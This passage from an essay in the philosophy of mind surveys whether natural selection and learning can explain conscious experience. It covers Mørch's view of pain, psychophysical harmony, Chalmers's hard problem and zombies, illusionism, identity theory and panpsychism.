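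Perhaps we just strongly associate pain with avoidance, either through learning or because the association benefited our ancestors. Mørch replies that we can imagine exceptions to other strong expectations. For example, we can imagine one thing pushing another without touching it, even though we expect that to be impossible. But she says we cannot imagine a pain that attracts people purely because of how it feels.

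The example of Maya is less convincing than it looks. When she steps on the nail, she presumably feels an immediate urge to stop the pain, so she may be noticing that urge rather than working out what the feeling will do. If the urge is part of the feeling, it is not surprising that people try to avoid the feeling. If the urge is separate, it is less clear that the feeling itself has to repel anyone.

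People with pain asymbolia recognise pain but do not mind it, which suggests that the sensation alone does not repel. Mørch replies that their pain lacks the unpleasant part of normal pain and so feels different. That is consistent with her view, but it means that the power to repel comes entirely from the unpleasantness, which is hard to describe without mentioning the wish for it to stop.

The view also has to fit with physics. If physical causes are enough to explain every movement of the body, a non-physical feeling could only cause what they already cause. Treating the feeling as physical is also difficult, because nothing in physics has effects that we could predict just from what it is like to have it. Mørch therefore suggests combining her view with Russellian monism, the theory that physics describes what things do but not what they are in themselves, and that their inner nature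 is experience or something closely related to it. This could give feelings effects without interrupting physical causes, but the explanation of why burns hurt would then depend on a very large claim about the whole physical world.

### Lucky laws and an argument for God

The philosophers Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett broaden the puzzle in *Psychophysical Harmony*. They use the term to mean that experiences fit with physical states, and with each other, in strikingly fortunate ways. Pain, for example, goes with avoidance, the behaviour it gives us reason for. Our reports also fit our experiences, since people who say they are in pain usually are. We can imagine people who behave and talk exactly as we do but have quite different experiences, such as someone who praises a meal while feeling only agony.

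Cutter and Crummett argue that this harmony is strong evidence for God, or at least against standard naturalistic atheism. Crummett suggested to Premier Unbelievable that a benevolent God might want us to be able to respond rationally to things. If that is likely, and harmony would otherwise be a remarkable accident, harmony makes God's existence more probable.

The size of this effect depends on the same assumptions as James's argument. If a few simple laws produce all the harmony, it needs much less luck than if each case were independent. Some pain is also hard to reconcile with a benevolent designer. For example, an animal caught by a predator may suffer even though it can no longer escape. If pain affects behaviour, selection explains this fairly well, because a pain system that reacts to every injury can be useful on average even if it sometimes does no good. Mørch sets theism aside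 partly because of the problem of evil and partly because it is less simple, but she accepts that readers without these worries could take her argument to support either theism or her own view.

Naturalists can also deny that much luck was involved. The philosopher Adam Pautz argues that the mere possibility of experiences and physical states occurring without each other is not enough to make their harmony a suspicious coincidence. He thinks that conclusion requires further assumptions, including that conscious states are distinct from all of a person's physical and functional states. Anyone who identifies pain with a brain state rejects this assumption, but must still address Robinson's worry about why such an identity seems so arbitrary.

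*Consciousness, Harmony, Anthropic Reasoning* responds with anthropic reasoning, which takes into account that we could only observe a world that allows us to exist. This helps with some puzzles about the physical constants, because if there are many universes and only a few allow life, living observers will find themselves in one of those few. Mørch objects that it does not help here, because creatures with mismatched feelings would still be alive and conscious. An anthropic answer would have to show that such creatures could not ask why feelings match what helps and harms them, perhaps because their thoughts would be as badly matched as their feelings. That might work for severe mismatches, but it is less plausible for a creature that thinks clearly and finds eating painful.

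Mørch also considers whether harmony could just be chance. Good luck does not always need a special explanation. If someone wins the lottery ten times in a row, we suspect cheating because we know people want to win and sometimes cheat. If we could rule out cheating, we might have to accept the person was lucky. But Mørch thinks chance is a poor explanation when another hypothesis makes the match much more likely, as she believes hers does.

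Schmid argues in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony* that even laws attaching the right feelings to the right brain states would produce no experience in a universe without those states. We therefore also need to explain why the laws fit what the universe contains well enough to produce any experience at all.

### How closely must feelings follow the brain?

Whatever connects feelings with brains has to be fairly reliable, or selection on the brain could not keep feelings in line. Williams (2025), in *Qualia & Natural Selection*, tries to work out how reliable. He applies the Price equation, which Borgstede and Eggert used for learning, to the qualities of experience. His main result is this limit:

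|ρ(w, q)| ≤ ŝ × |ρ(w, s)|

- s is a structural trait, such as how strongly a brain state makes an animal withdraw.
- q is a quality of experience, such as how unpleasant that state feels.
- w is fitness.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between two things, from −1 to 1. The vertical bars mean that we ignore its sign.
- ŝ (read "s hat") is the fidelity, from 0 to 1. It measures how far the structural trait determines the quality.

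If the structural trait correlates with fitness at 0.5 and the fidelity is 0.4, unpleasantness can correlate with fitness at 0.2 at most. If the fidelity is zero, selection on the brain has no systematic effect on how things feel.

Changes from other sources, such as mutation, can also overwhelm selection, more easily when the fidelity is low. In one of Williams's simulations, where the fidelity was only 0.006, the structural trait rose steadily along with fitness, but the quality fluctuated chaotically.

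The formula does not always hold, because correlation only measures how closely a relationship follows a straight line. Suppose a brain trait has three equally common values, the middle value gives the highest fitness, and the other two give equally low fitness. The correlation between the trait and fitness is then zero. If the middle value also feels best and the other two feel equally worse, pleasantness correlates perfectly with fitness, although by the formula the correlation should be zero. Williams also derives a weaker limit that does hold in this example, which is that the correlation between quality and fitness cannot exceed ŝ.

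Williams's work helps epiphenomenalists by showing that if a certain experience reliably accompanies a useful brain state, selection can make the experience common even if the experience does nothing. But the connection would be just as reliable if every useful brain state felt awful. Williams assumes some connection between structure and the quality of experience and does not try to derive it. A reliable connection is therefore necessary for selection to keep feelings matched to what helps and harms us, but it does not explain why helpful things feel good and harmful things feel bad, rather than the reverse.

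### Experience as a by-product

Selection could spread an experience in this way without the experience being an adaptation. Mikhalevich points out that a feature may always accompany a useful trait yet contribute nothing to its usefulness. Suppose a quirk of development made all birds' feathers blue. Every wing would be blue, but birds would fly just as well if their feathers were another colour.

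The same could be true of experience, even if selection favoured valence and valence were always felt. Mikhalevich argues that we would still have to show that valence worked better because it was felt.

Mikhalevich argues that we have no independent evidence that experience is complex or demanding of resources, which are the reasons people sometimes give for assuming it must be an adaptation rather than an accident. She adds that anyone who calls it a by-product must still explain which useful trait it accompanies and how development connects the two. Experience might also have begun as a by-product and later acquired a use, for instance in making complex decisions.

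Perhaps only part of experience is a by-product. Selection could have favoured the unpleasantness of burns and of extreme cold, while the difference between how burning and freezing feel came from how the nervous system happens to be built. This would fit Robinson's point that there is little reason for selection to determine the exact details of a feeling.

A by-product can follow a useful process closely, as the sound of a heartbeat follows the pumping of the heart. So the match between feelings and what helps or harms us does not by itself show that feelings do anything. But we know how the heart's closing valves make a noise and why faster beats make the noise more frequent. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why the brain activity that pulls a hand out of a fire should hurt rather than feel pleasant.

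## Do selection and learning explain experience or only describe what it does?

Chalmers thinks that no theory of the usual kind, however complete, could explain why a burn hurts. If he is right, theories of selection and learning can at most describe what experience does. But the explanation may be missing only because neuroscience is young.

### Structure, function and what they leave out

Chalmers made this argument in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* and in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Applied to selection and learning, it has four steps:

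1. Theories of selection and learning describe structure and function, meaning how things are arranged, what they do and how they change. The replicator equation describes how the shares of variants change, and the temporal-difference rule describes how a learner's estimates change.
2. From facts about structure and function, we can work out only more facts about structure and function. Someone who knew every connection in a rat's brain might work out which way the rat will turn in a maze and how its dopamine neurons will fire.
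3. None of this settles whether the rat feels anything. We can suppose that it feels nothing without contradicting any of these facts.
4. These theories therefore do not, by themselves, explain why there is experience.

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers states the second step of the argument as "structure and function only ever adds up to more structure and function". This is not a problem for most subjects, because once we know how the stomach breaks down food, for example, nobody asks why that process counts as digestion.

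David Chalmers applied his argument to a theory that Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990. They suggested that consciousness depends on groups of neurons firing in rhythm, 35 to 75 times a second, which might connect information about an object's colour with information about its shape. Chalmers argues that if they were right, we would know how a brain puts "red" and "round" together, but not why doing so feels like anything. He says the same about proposals that draw on chaos theory or quantum mechanics, which would supply new mechanisms without explaining why experience accompanies them.

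The argument is compatible with experience being useful, and Chalmers allows that it may play an important part in thinking. He also denies that he is arguing from present ignorance, since he grants his opponents a complete theory of the brain. But the argument depends on step 3, and what we can suppose without contradiction depends on how we understand our words. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can suppose that a glass contains water but no H₂O. Most replies to Chalmers attack either step 3 or the conclusion he draws from it.

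### Evolved beings without experience

In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. Chalmers's zombies are also physically identical to people. *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (Flanagan and Polger, 1995) defends "conscious inessentialism", the view that any intelligent thing we do consciously could in principle be done without consciousness. Flanagan and Polger do not think zombies exist, but they argue that if evolution could have produced equally capable creatures without experience, our capabilities do not explain why we have experience.

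They consider four popular explanations:

- A single stream of consciousness gives the brain's control centre only the most important information. But a control centre could receive selected information without any of it being conscious.
- Pain is an alarm. But evolution could have connected sensors for heat and injury directly to the right actions.
- Lust makes animals mate. But male luna moths fly miles towards a female's scent, and nobody has shown that an odour they experienced would guide them better than one they merely detected.
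- Feelings let an animal learn about dangers and mates that its inherited responses do not cover. But computers can learn without awareness, and so can people.

The stricter masking experiments found that people learn little or nothing about what to do from cues they cannot see, so the claim about people now looks weaker, though the claim about computers is unaffected.

The philosopher Todd Moody imagined a planet of zombies, people without experience, and argued that we could recognise them because they would never invent words such as "dream". Flanagan and Polger reply with a story about how zombies might invent such words. The zombies notice that some of them bump into trees, and they start to call pointing one's eyes in the right direction "seeing". While they recharge at night, their speech centres sometimes stay active and produce stories, which they report in the morning and call "dreams".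 One of them might also wonder whether the others are zombies.

This shows that such words could arise without experience, but Flanagan and Polger admit that this is extremely unlikely. Their admission matters more than they suggest, because if creatures without experience would almost never come to talk about experience as we do, our talk is some evidence that experience affects what we say.

Flanagan and Polger accept that consciousness may be essential to our particular kind of intelligence, and suspect that it helps people learn. Their argument leaves open what experience does in us, but it shows that identifying a useful function is not enough to explain why an animal has experience. We also need to explain why an unfelt process does not perform that function instead.

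### Why experience spread and how it could exist

People often confuse the question of why experience spread among animals once some of them had it with the question of how any animal could have it at all.

Selection can explain how feelings spread, but not how they first arose. Suppose that animals with feelings leave 10% more offspring than animals without them. If 1% of a population has feelings, they will be the majority after 49 generations. If no animal has feelings, their share in the replicator equation stays at zero forever, however useful feelings would be.

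The philosopher Steven Horst makes a similar point by imagining an organ that is a perpetual motion machine. An animal with this organ would never need to eat, so selection would strongly favour it. But the organ's usefulness cannot explain how it could exist, and no mutation could produce it. Biologists can normally attribute a trait's first appearance to random mutation because they have no reason to doubt that a change in DNA could produce, say, a longer beak. If Chalmers is right, they do have reason to doubt that physical changes alone could produce experience.

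Horst agrees that experience exists and perpetual motion machines do not, but says this difference does not damage his argument, because nobody who thinks there is a hard problem doubts that experience exists. Chemistry, embryology and neuroscience would still have to show how a change in DNA leads to experience, and in his view selection contributes nothing to that.

Natural selection can help explain how experience arose, because it can build complex structures as well as spread them. The many parts of an eye would almost certainly never have come together if earlier, simpler eyes had not spread first. If experience depends on an equally complicated brain, selection is a large part of the reason such brains exist. But it does not explain why having one feels like anything. Learning can likewise explain why someone keeps going back for chocolate, but not why they experience a taste when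 they eat it.

In *The Evolution of Consciousness*, Bidner and Francois show how easily the question of why experience exists merges with the question of what it does. They write that to explain consciousness "we must explain the function of experience itself", and propose that experience helps people find trustworthy partners. A visible sign of honesty, such as a green beard, would soon fail because cheats would copy it. But what people feel depends on their character, so someone who learns how a stranger feels about a beggar can guess how the stranger will behave. Bidner and Francois treat experiences as labels that a brain attaches to its own activity. This might explain why such labels were useful, but it doesn't explain why they are experienced, since the labels on library books are also useful and nobody thinks they are experiences.

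*Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000) responds to Flanagan and Polger's challenge by arguing that experience is an adaptation. If it is, we can explain why experience spread, but we still need to explain how it could exist.

### Would a function make zombies impossible?

Fitch and colleagues think that finding a function for experience would do more than describe what it does. They argue that if experience has any function of its own, there could be no zombies, creatures that behave exactly as we do but have no experience. Selection can favour experience only through its effects on behaviour, and a creature without experience would lack those effects and so behave differently. Suppose people need to feel the painfulness of pain to learn to avoid the place where they were hurt. Someone without that feeling who stepped on a nail might still shout "ouch", but would walk the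 same way again the next day.

Whether the argument begs the question depends on what "a function of its own" means. It could mean a job that only experience does in actual animals. Only the heart pumps blood around a healthy body, but a machine can replace it, and something unfelt might likewise do the job of pain in a zombie. It could also mean a job that nothing except experience could possibly do. If there were such a job, zombies would be impossible, so people who believe zombies are possible deny that there is one. The argument therefore begs the question unless someone can show independently that such a job exists. Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that others may see it this way, and reply that siding with the zombie argument means giving up too soon.

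One can accept both that experience has a function and that zombies, creatures that function as we do but have no experience, are possible. *Zombies explained* (2000) argues that a theory can allow for zombies and still avoid epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects.

The argument is a bigger problem for Chalmers than for Flanagan and Polger. He thinks physical laws probably account for all physical events and that the laws connecting brains with experience do not interfere with them. This view would be wrong if experiments showed that a feeling changes behaviour in a way that brain activity cannot explain. But showing that a painful brain process has useful effects would not count against him, because he expects that. Even if experience were proven to have a function, his main question would remain open, since he holds that an explanation of what experience does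 is not necessarily an explanation of why it exists.

### "And then what happens?"

Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, denied that the existence of experience is a separate question. He proposed replacing the hard problem with the "hard question" of what happens once something has entered consciousness. For a pain, the answer would include everything the pain changes in attention, memory, mood, speech and later choices. Dennett expected the hard problem to disappear piece by piece as researchers worked out these details.

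He thought the hard problem seems compelling because people misunderstand perception. The eye turns light into nerve signals, and the brain only has to use them. People imagine that the brain also turns the signals back into colours for an inner viewer. The information on a DVD does work like this, because engineers designed it for recreating a picture on a screen, but the brain has no inner screen and nobody to watch it.

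Dennett takes an illustration from TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program. TeX puts "glue" between words, which stretches or shrinks until each line fits the page. Nothing in the computer is sticky, and there is no more to the glue than what the program does with it. Dennett thought the felt quality of a colour might be similar. If so, someone who knew everything that quality did would have nothing left to discover about it.

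But the dispute is about whether feelings are like TeX's glue. Chalmers objects that Dennett assumes only functions need explaining. Dennett had also suggested that nothing is left if we take away the functions. Chalmers answers with a comparison from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Without hue, there might be no colour, but colours also have brightness and saturation. Similarly, experience might be impossible without certain functions and still be more than those functions.

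Chalmers adds that in informal surveys most people, even at Dennett's own university, think that something besides functions needs explaining. This is a reason to ask Dennett for a strong argument, but it doesn't show that most people are right.

### Experience as an illusion

Some of Dennett's allies think that this widespread conviction is what needs explaining. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares the situation to meeting someone who seems to move objects by thought alone. We could revise physics, look for a known force that does it, or, as Frankish recommends, look for the trick. He denies that there is experience in Chalmers's sense, with a felt quality of its own. He then has to explain why people are so sure that there is, which he calls the illusion problem.

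Illusionists accept that people have toothaches and that toothaches matter to them. They think that when people attend to a toothache, they detect a complicated brain state but misrepresent it as a simple, private quality. Nicholas Humphrey compares this to looking at an ungainly object built by the psychologist Richard Gregory. From one angle, the object looks like a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions, and we can only look inward from the equivalent of that angle.

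If illusionism is true, experience is much easier to explain by selection. The illusion consists in how a brain represents itself, so biologists can study how it arose and spread in the usual way. Humphrey suggests that selection favoured the illusion because it gave animals a new interest in their own existence.

Frankish also uses zombies against Chalmers. If we can fully explain why people believe in flying saucers without mentioning flying saucers, we have a good reason to doubt that there are any. A zombie with a brain like ours would insist that it had experiences, as sure of this as we are, and its brain would fully explain why it said so. The same explanation would apply to us, so our certainty would not be evidence that we have experiences. Chalmers acknowledges that this argument has force but does not accept it.

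Pain is a hard case for illusionists. Gregory's object can look like an impossible triangle without being one, but if someone seems to be in agony, in the sense that it seems so to them, that already sounds like the experience we wanted to explain. Illusionists answer that "seeming" means only that the brain represents a pain and makes the person judge that they are in pain. This answer doesn't assume the experience it is meant to explain, but illusionists then have to explain how representations that nobody feels could be so convincing. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish concedes that they can so far offer only "vague sketches" of how this might happen.

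In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia raises the further worry that if we deny our judgements about consciousness any rational basis, we also undermine the evidence we used to build our picture of the physical world. This worry seems less serious, because a brain could get reliable information about the world through states that it misrepresents to itself.

### Experience as a brain process

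Other physicalists accept that experience is real and say it is identical with some physical process. They say we can imagine the brain process occurring without the pain only because we can think about the same thing in two ways, by feeling it and by describing it. Flanagan and Polger note that anyone who identifies mental states with brain states will deny that two brains could be in exactly the same state while only one was conscious.

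If experience were identical to a certain kind of brain process, the two questions about evolution would be about the same thing. Experience would have first occurred when that process did, and whatever explains the process would explain the experience. Asking how the process then gave rise to experience would be like asking how H₂O gives rise to water. The philosopher David Papineau holds that identities are not the sort of thing we explain.

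Chalmers replies that in other cases we can work out why an identity holds. Anyone who knows what DNA does, and knows that a gene is whatever passes on inherited traits, can conclude that genes are made of DNA, so geneticists do not need a separate "Genetic Identity Hypothesis". Someone who knew all the physical facts about the life of Samuel Clemens could work out that he was Mark Twain. But someone who knew everything about the brain and knew what "pain" means could not work out which brain process, if any, was pain. The identity would have to be an additional basic fact, and Chalmers finds such facts elsewhere only in the fundamental laws of nature.

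He concludes that calling the connection an identity rather than a law makes little difference to the explanation. This is a strong objection to any claim to have explained experience entirely in terms of the brain. But the choice still matters, because an identity gives pain all the effects of the brain process, which lets selection act on it.

### The precedents of life and genes

Vitalists thought that living things needed a vital force because they could not see how ordinary matter could be alive. Lewis (2026) claims in *The View From Inside* that everything else that once seemed to need more than a physical explanation has eventually been explained physically. Fitch and colleagues likewise expect experience to be explained physically, as life was.

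Chalmers answers that vitalists had a different doubt, which was whether physical processes could do what living things do, such as reproduce and adapt. That doubt disappeared when biochemists showed how they do. Chalmers already grants that physical processes can do everything a brain does, so evidence that they can doesn't answer his objection. Vitalists had also invented the vital force to explain other things and could drop it when they found a better explanation, but experience is itself one of the things we want to explain.

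Chalmers says the same about heat. Physicists have explained why heat expands metals and starts fires, and have left out only how warmth feels. He adds that it would be hard to find many people who ever thought there was more to explain about life than its structure and functions. One exception is *Life and experience as irreducible dimensions of nature* (2026), which treats life as irreducible too.

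His answer shows that past successes do not guarantee success with experience. But he does not fully answer Fitch and colleagues' second point, that scientists came to understand properly what temperature and genes are only while investigating them. If our idea of experience also changes, step 3 of his argument may no longer seem obvious. Fitch and colleagues themselves call this a bet, and nobody has yet described a new idea of experience that would have this effect.

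Klein and Barron more modestly compare their work to Thomas Hunt Morgan's. Morgan's group could map genes because genes further apart on a chromosome separate more often in a fruit fly's offspring. Suppose genes A and B separate in 1% of offspring, and B and C in 3%. A and C should then separate in about 4% if B lies between them, or about 2% if A lies between B and C. Geneticists could check this without knowing what genes were made of.

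Chalmers thinks it is reasonable to look for the brain process behind experience, as Klein and Barron do, but he calls such work incomplete because we would still need to know why experience arises from that process. The history of genetics gives some encouragement that the process can be found. But finding the molecule that does the job of a gene completed the explanation because "gene" already meant something with that job. If Chalmers is right, "experience" doesn't just mean something with a certain job, so finding the process behind it would not complete the explanation.

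### Experience as older than evolution

Chalmers suggests taking experience as fundamental, as physicists do with mass and charge. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell and others could not explain electromagnetism mechanically, so they added electric charge and electromagnetic forces to the basic features of the world. Chalmers would similarly add laws connecting physical processes with experiences. Selection would explain why there are animals with complicated brains, and the laws would determine what those animals feel. The theory would not explain why there is experience, but he points out that physics does not explain why there is matter either.

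The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* defines panpsychism as the claim that everything is conscious to some degree. On this view, matter had very simple experience before evolution began, and evolution shaped it into the pains, tastes and colours that animals experience. There would be something it is like to be an electron, even though it would not feel pain or see red.

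William James gave an evolutionary reason for panpsychism in *The Principles of Psychology*. Evolution rearranges what is already there, so it would be odd for something entirely new to appear partway through. If experience was present from the beginning, there was no first moment of feeling to explain. This fits the point that selection can spread and rearrange things but cannot show how experience is possible. However, rearranging matter does produce new properties. Water is liquid, for example, though no single water molecule is. A panpsychist has to argue that experience is different, as Chalmers does with his claim about structure and function.

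James rejected the idea that small experiences add up to a larger one. If twelve people each think of one word of a sentence, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence, however closely they stand together. Similarly, if every particle in a bee has its own tiny experience, it does not follow that the bee has any. Selection can bring the particles together, but panpsychists still have to explain how an animal could have experiences.

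*The Problem with Phi* makes a related objection to theories that attribute a primitive form of consciousness to systems that cannot think. If this primitive form is very different from ordinary consciousness, the two may be unrelated, and we then have two mysteries instead of one. Frankish finds it extravagant to attribute experience to all matter just to give experience a role in what animals do.

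### The assumptions that decide the matter

These views disagree about what experience is and what counts as explaining it, though they can agree completely on how selection and learning affect behaviour.

| View | The assumption it depends on | What selection and learning explain if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | There is more to experience than structure and function, and a full explanation would let us work out that it exists | Why there are animals with the brains that experience accompanies |
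| Dennett and Frankish | Once we have explained what the brain does, including why we are convinced there is something more, nothing is left | In principle, both the origin and the spread of everything we call consciousness |
| Identity theorists | An explanation can end with an identity that we cannot work out from the physical facts | The origin and spread of a brain process that is the experience |
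| Fitch and colleagues | Experience does something that evolved animals could not do without it, and later science will show how it arises | Why experience spread |
| Panpsychists | Matter has simple experiences that can combine into an animal's | How experience took the forms it has in animals |

Experiments on learning could test whether animals need experience for some of the things they do. Such experiments are much less likely to settle whether there is more to experience than what it does. Chalmers admits that his own arguments assume there is, and he accuses Dennett of assuming there is not. He suggests that beyond a certain point the two sides might agree to disagree and get on with their own research.
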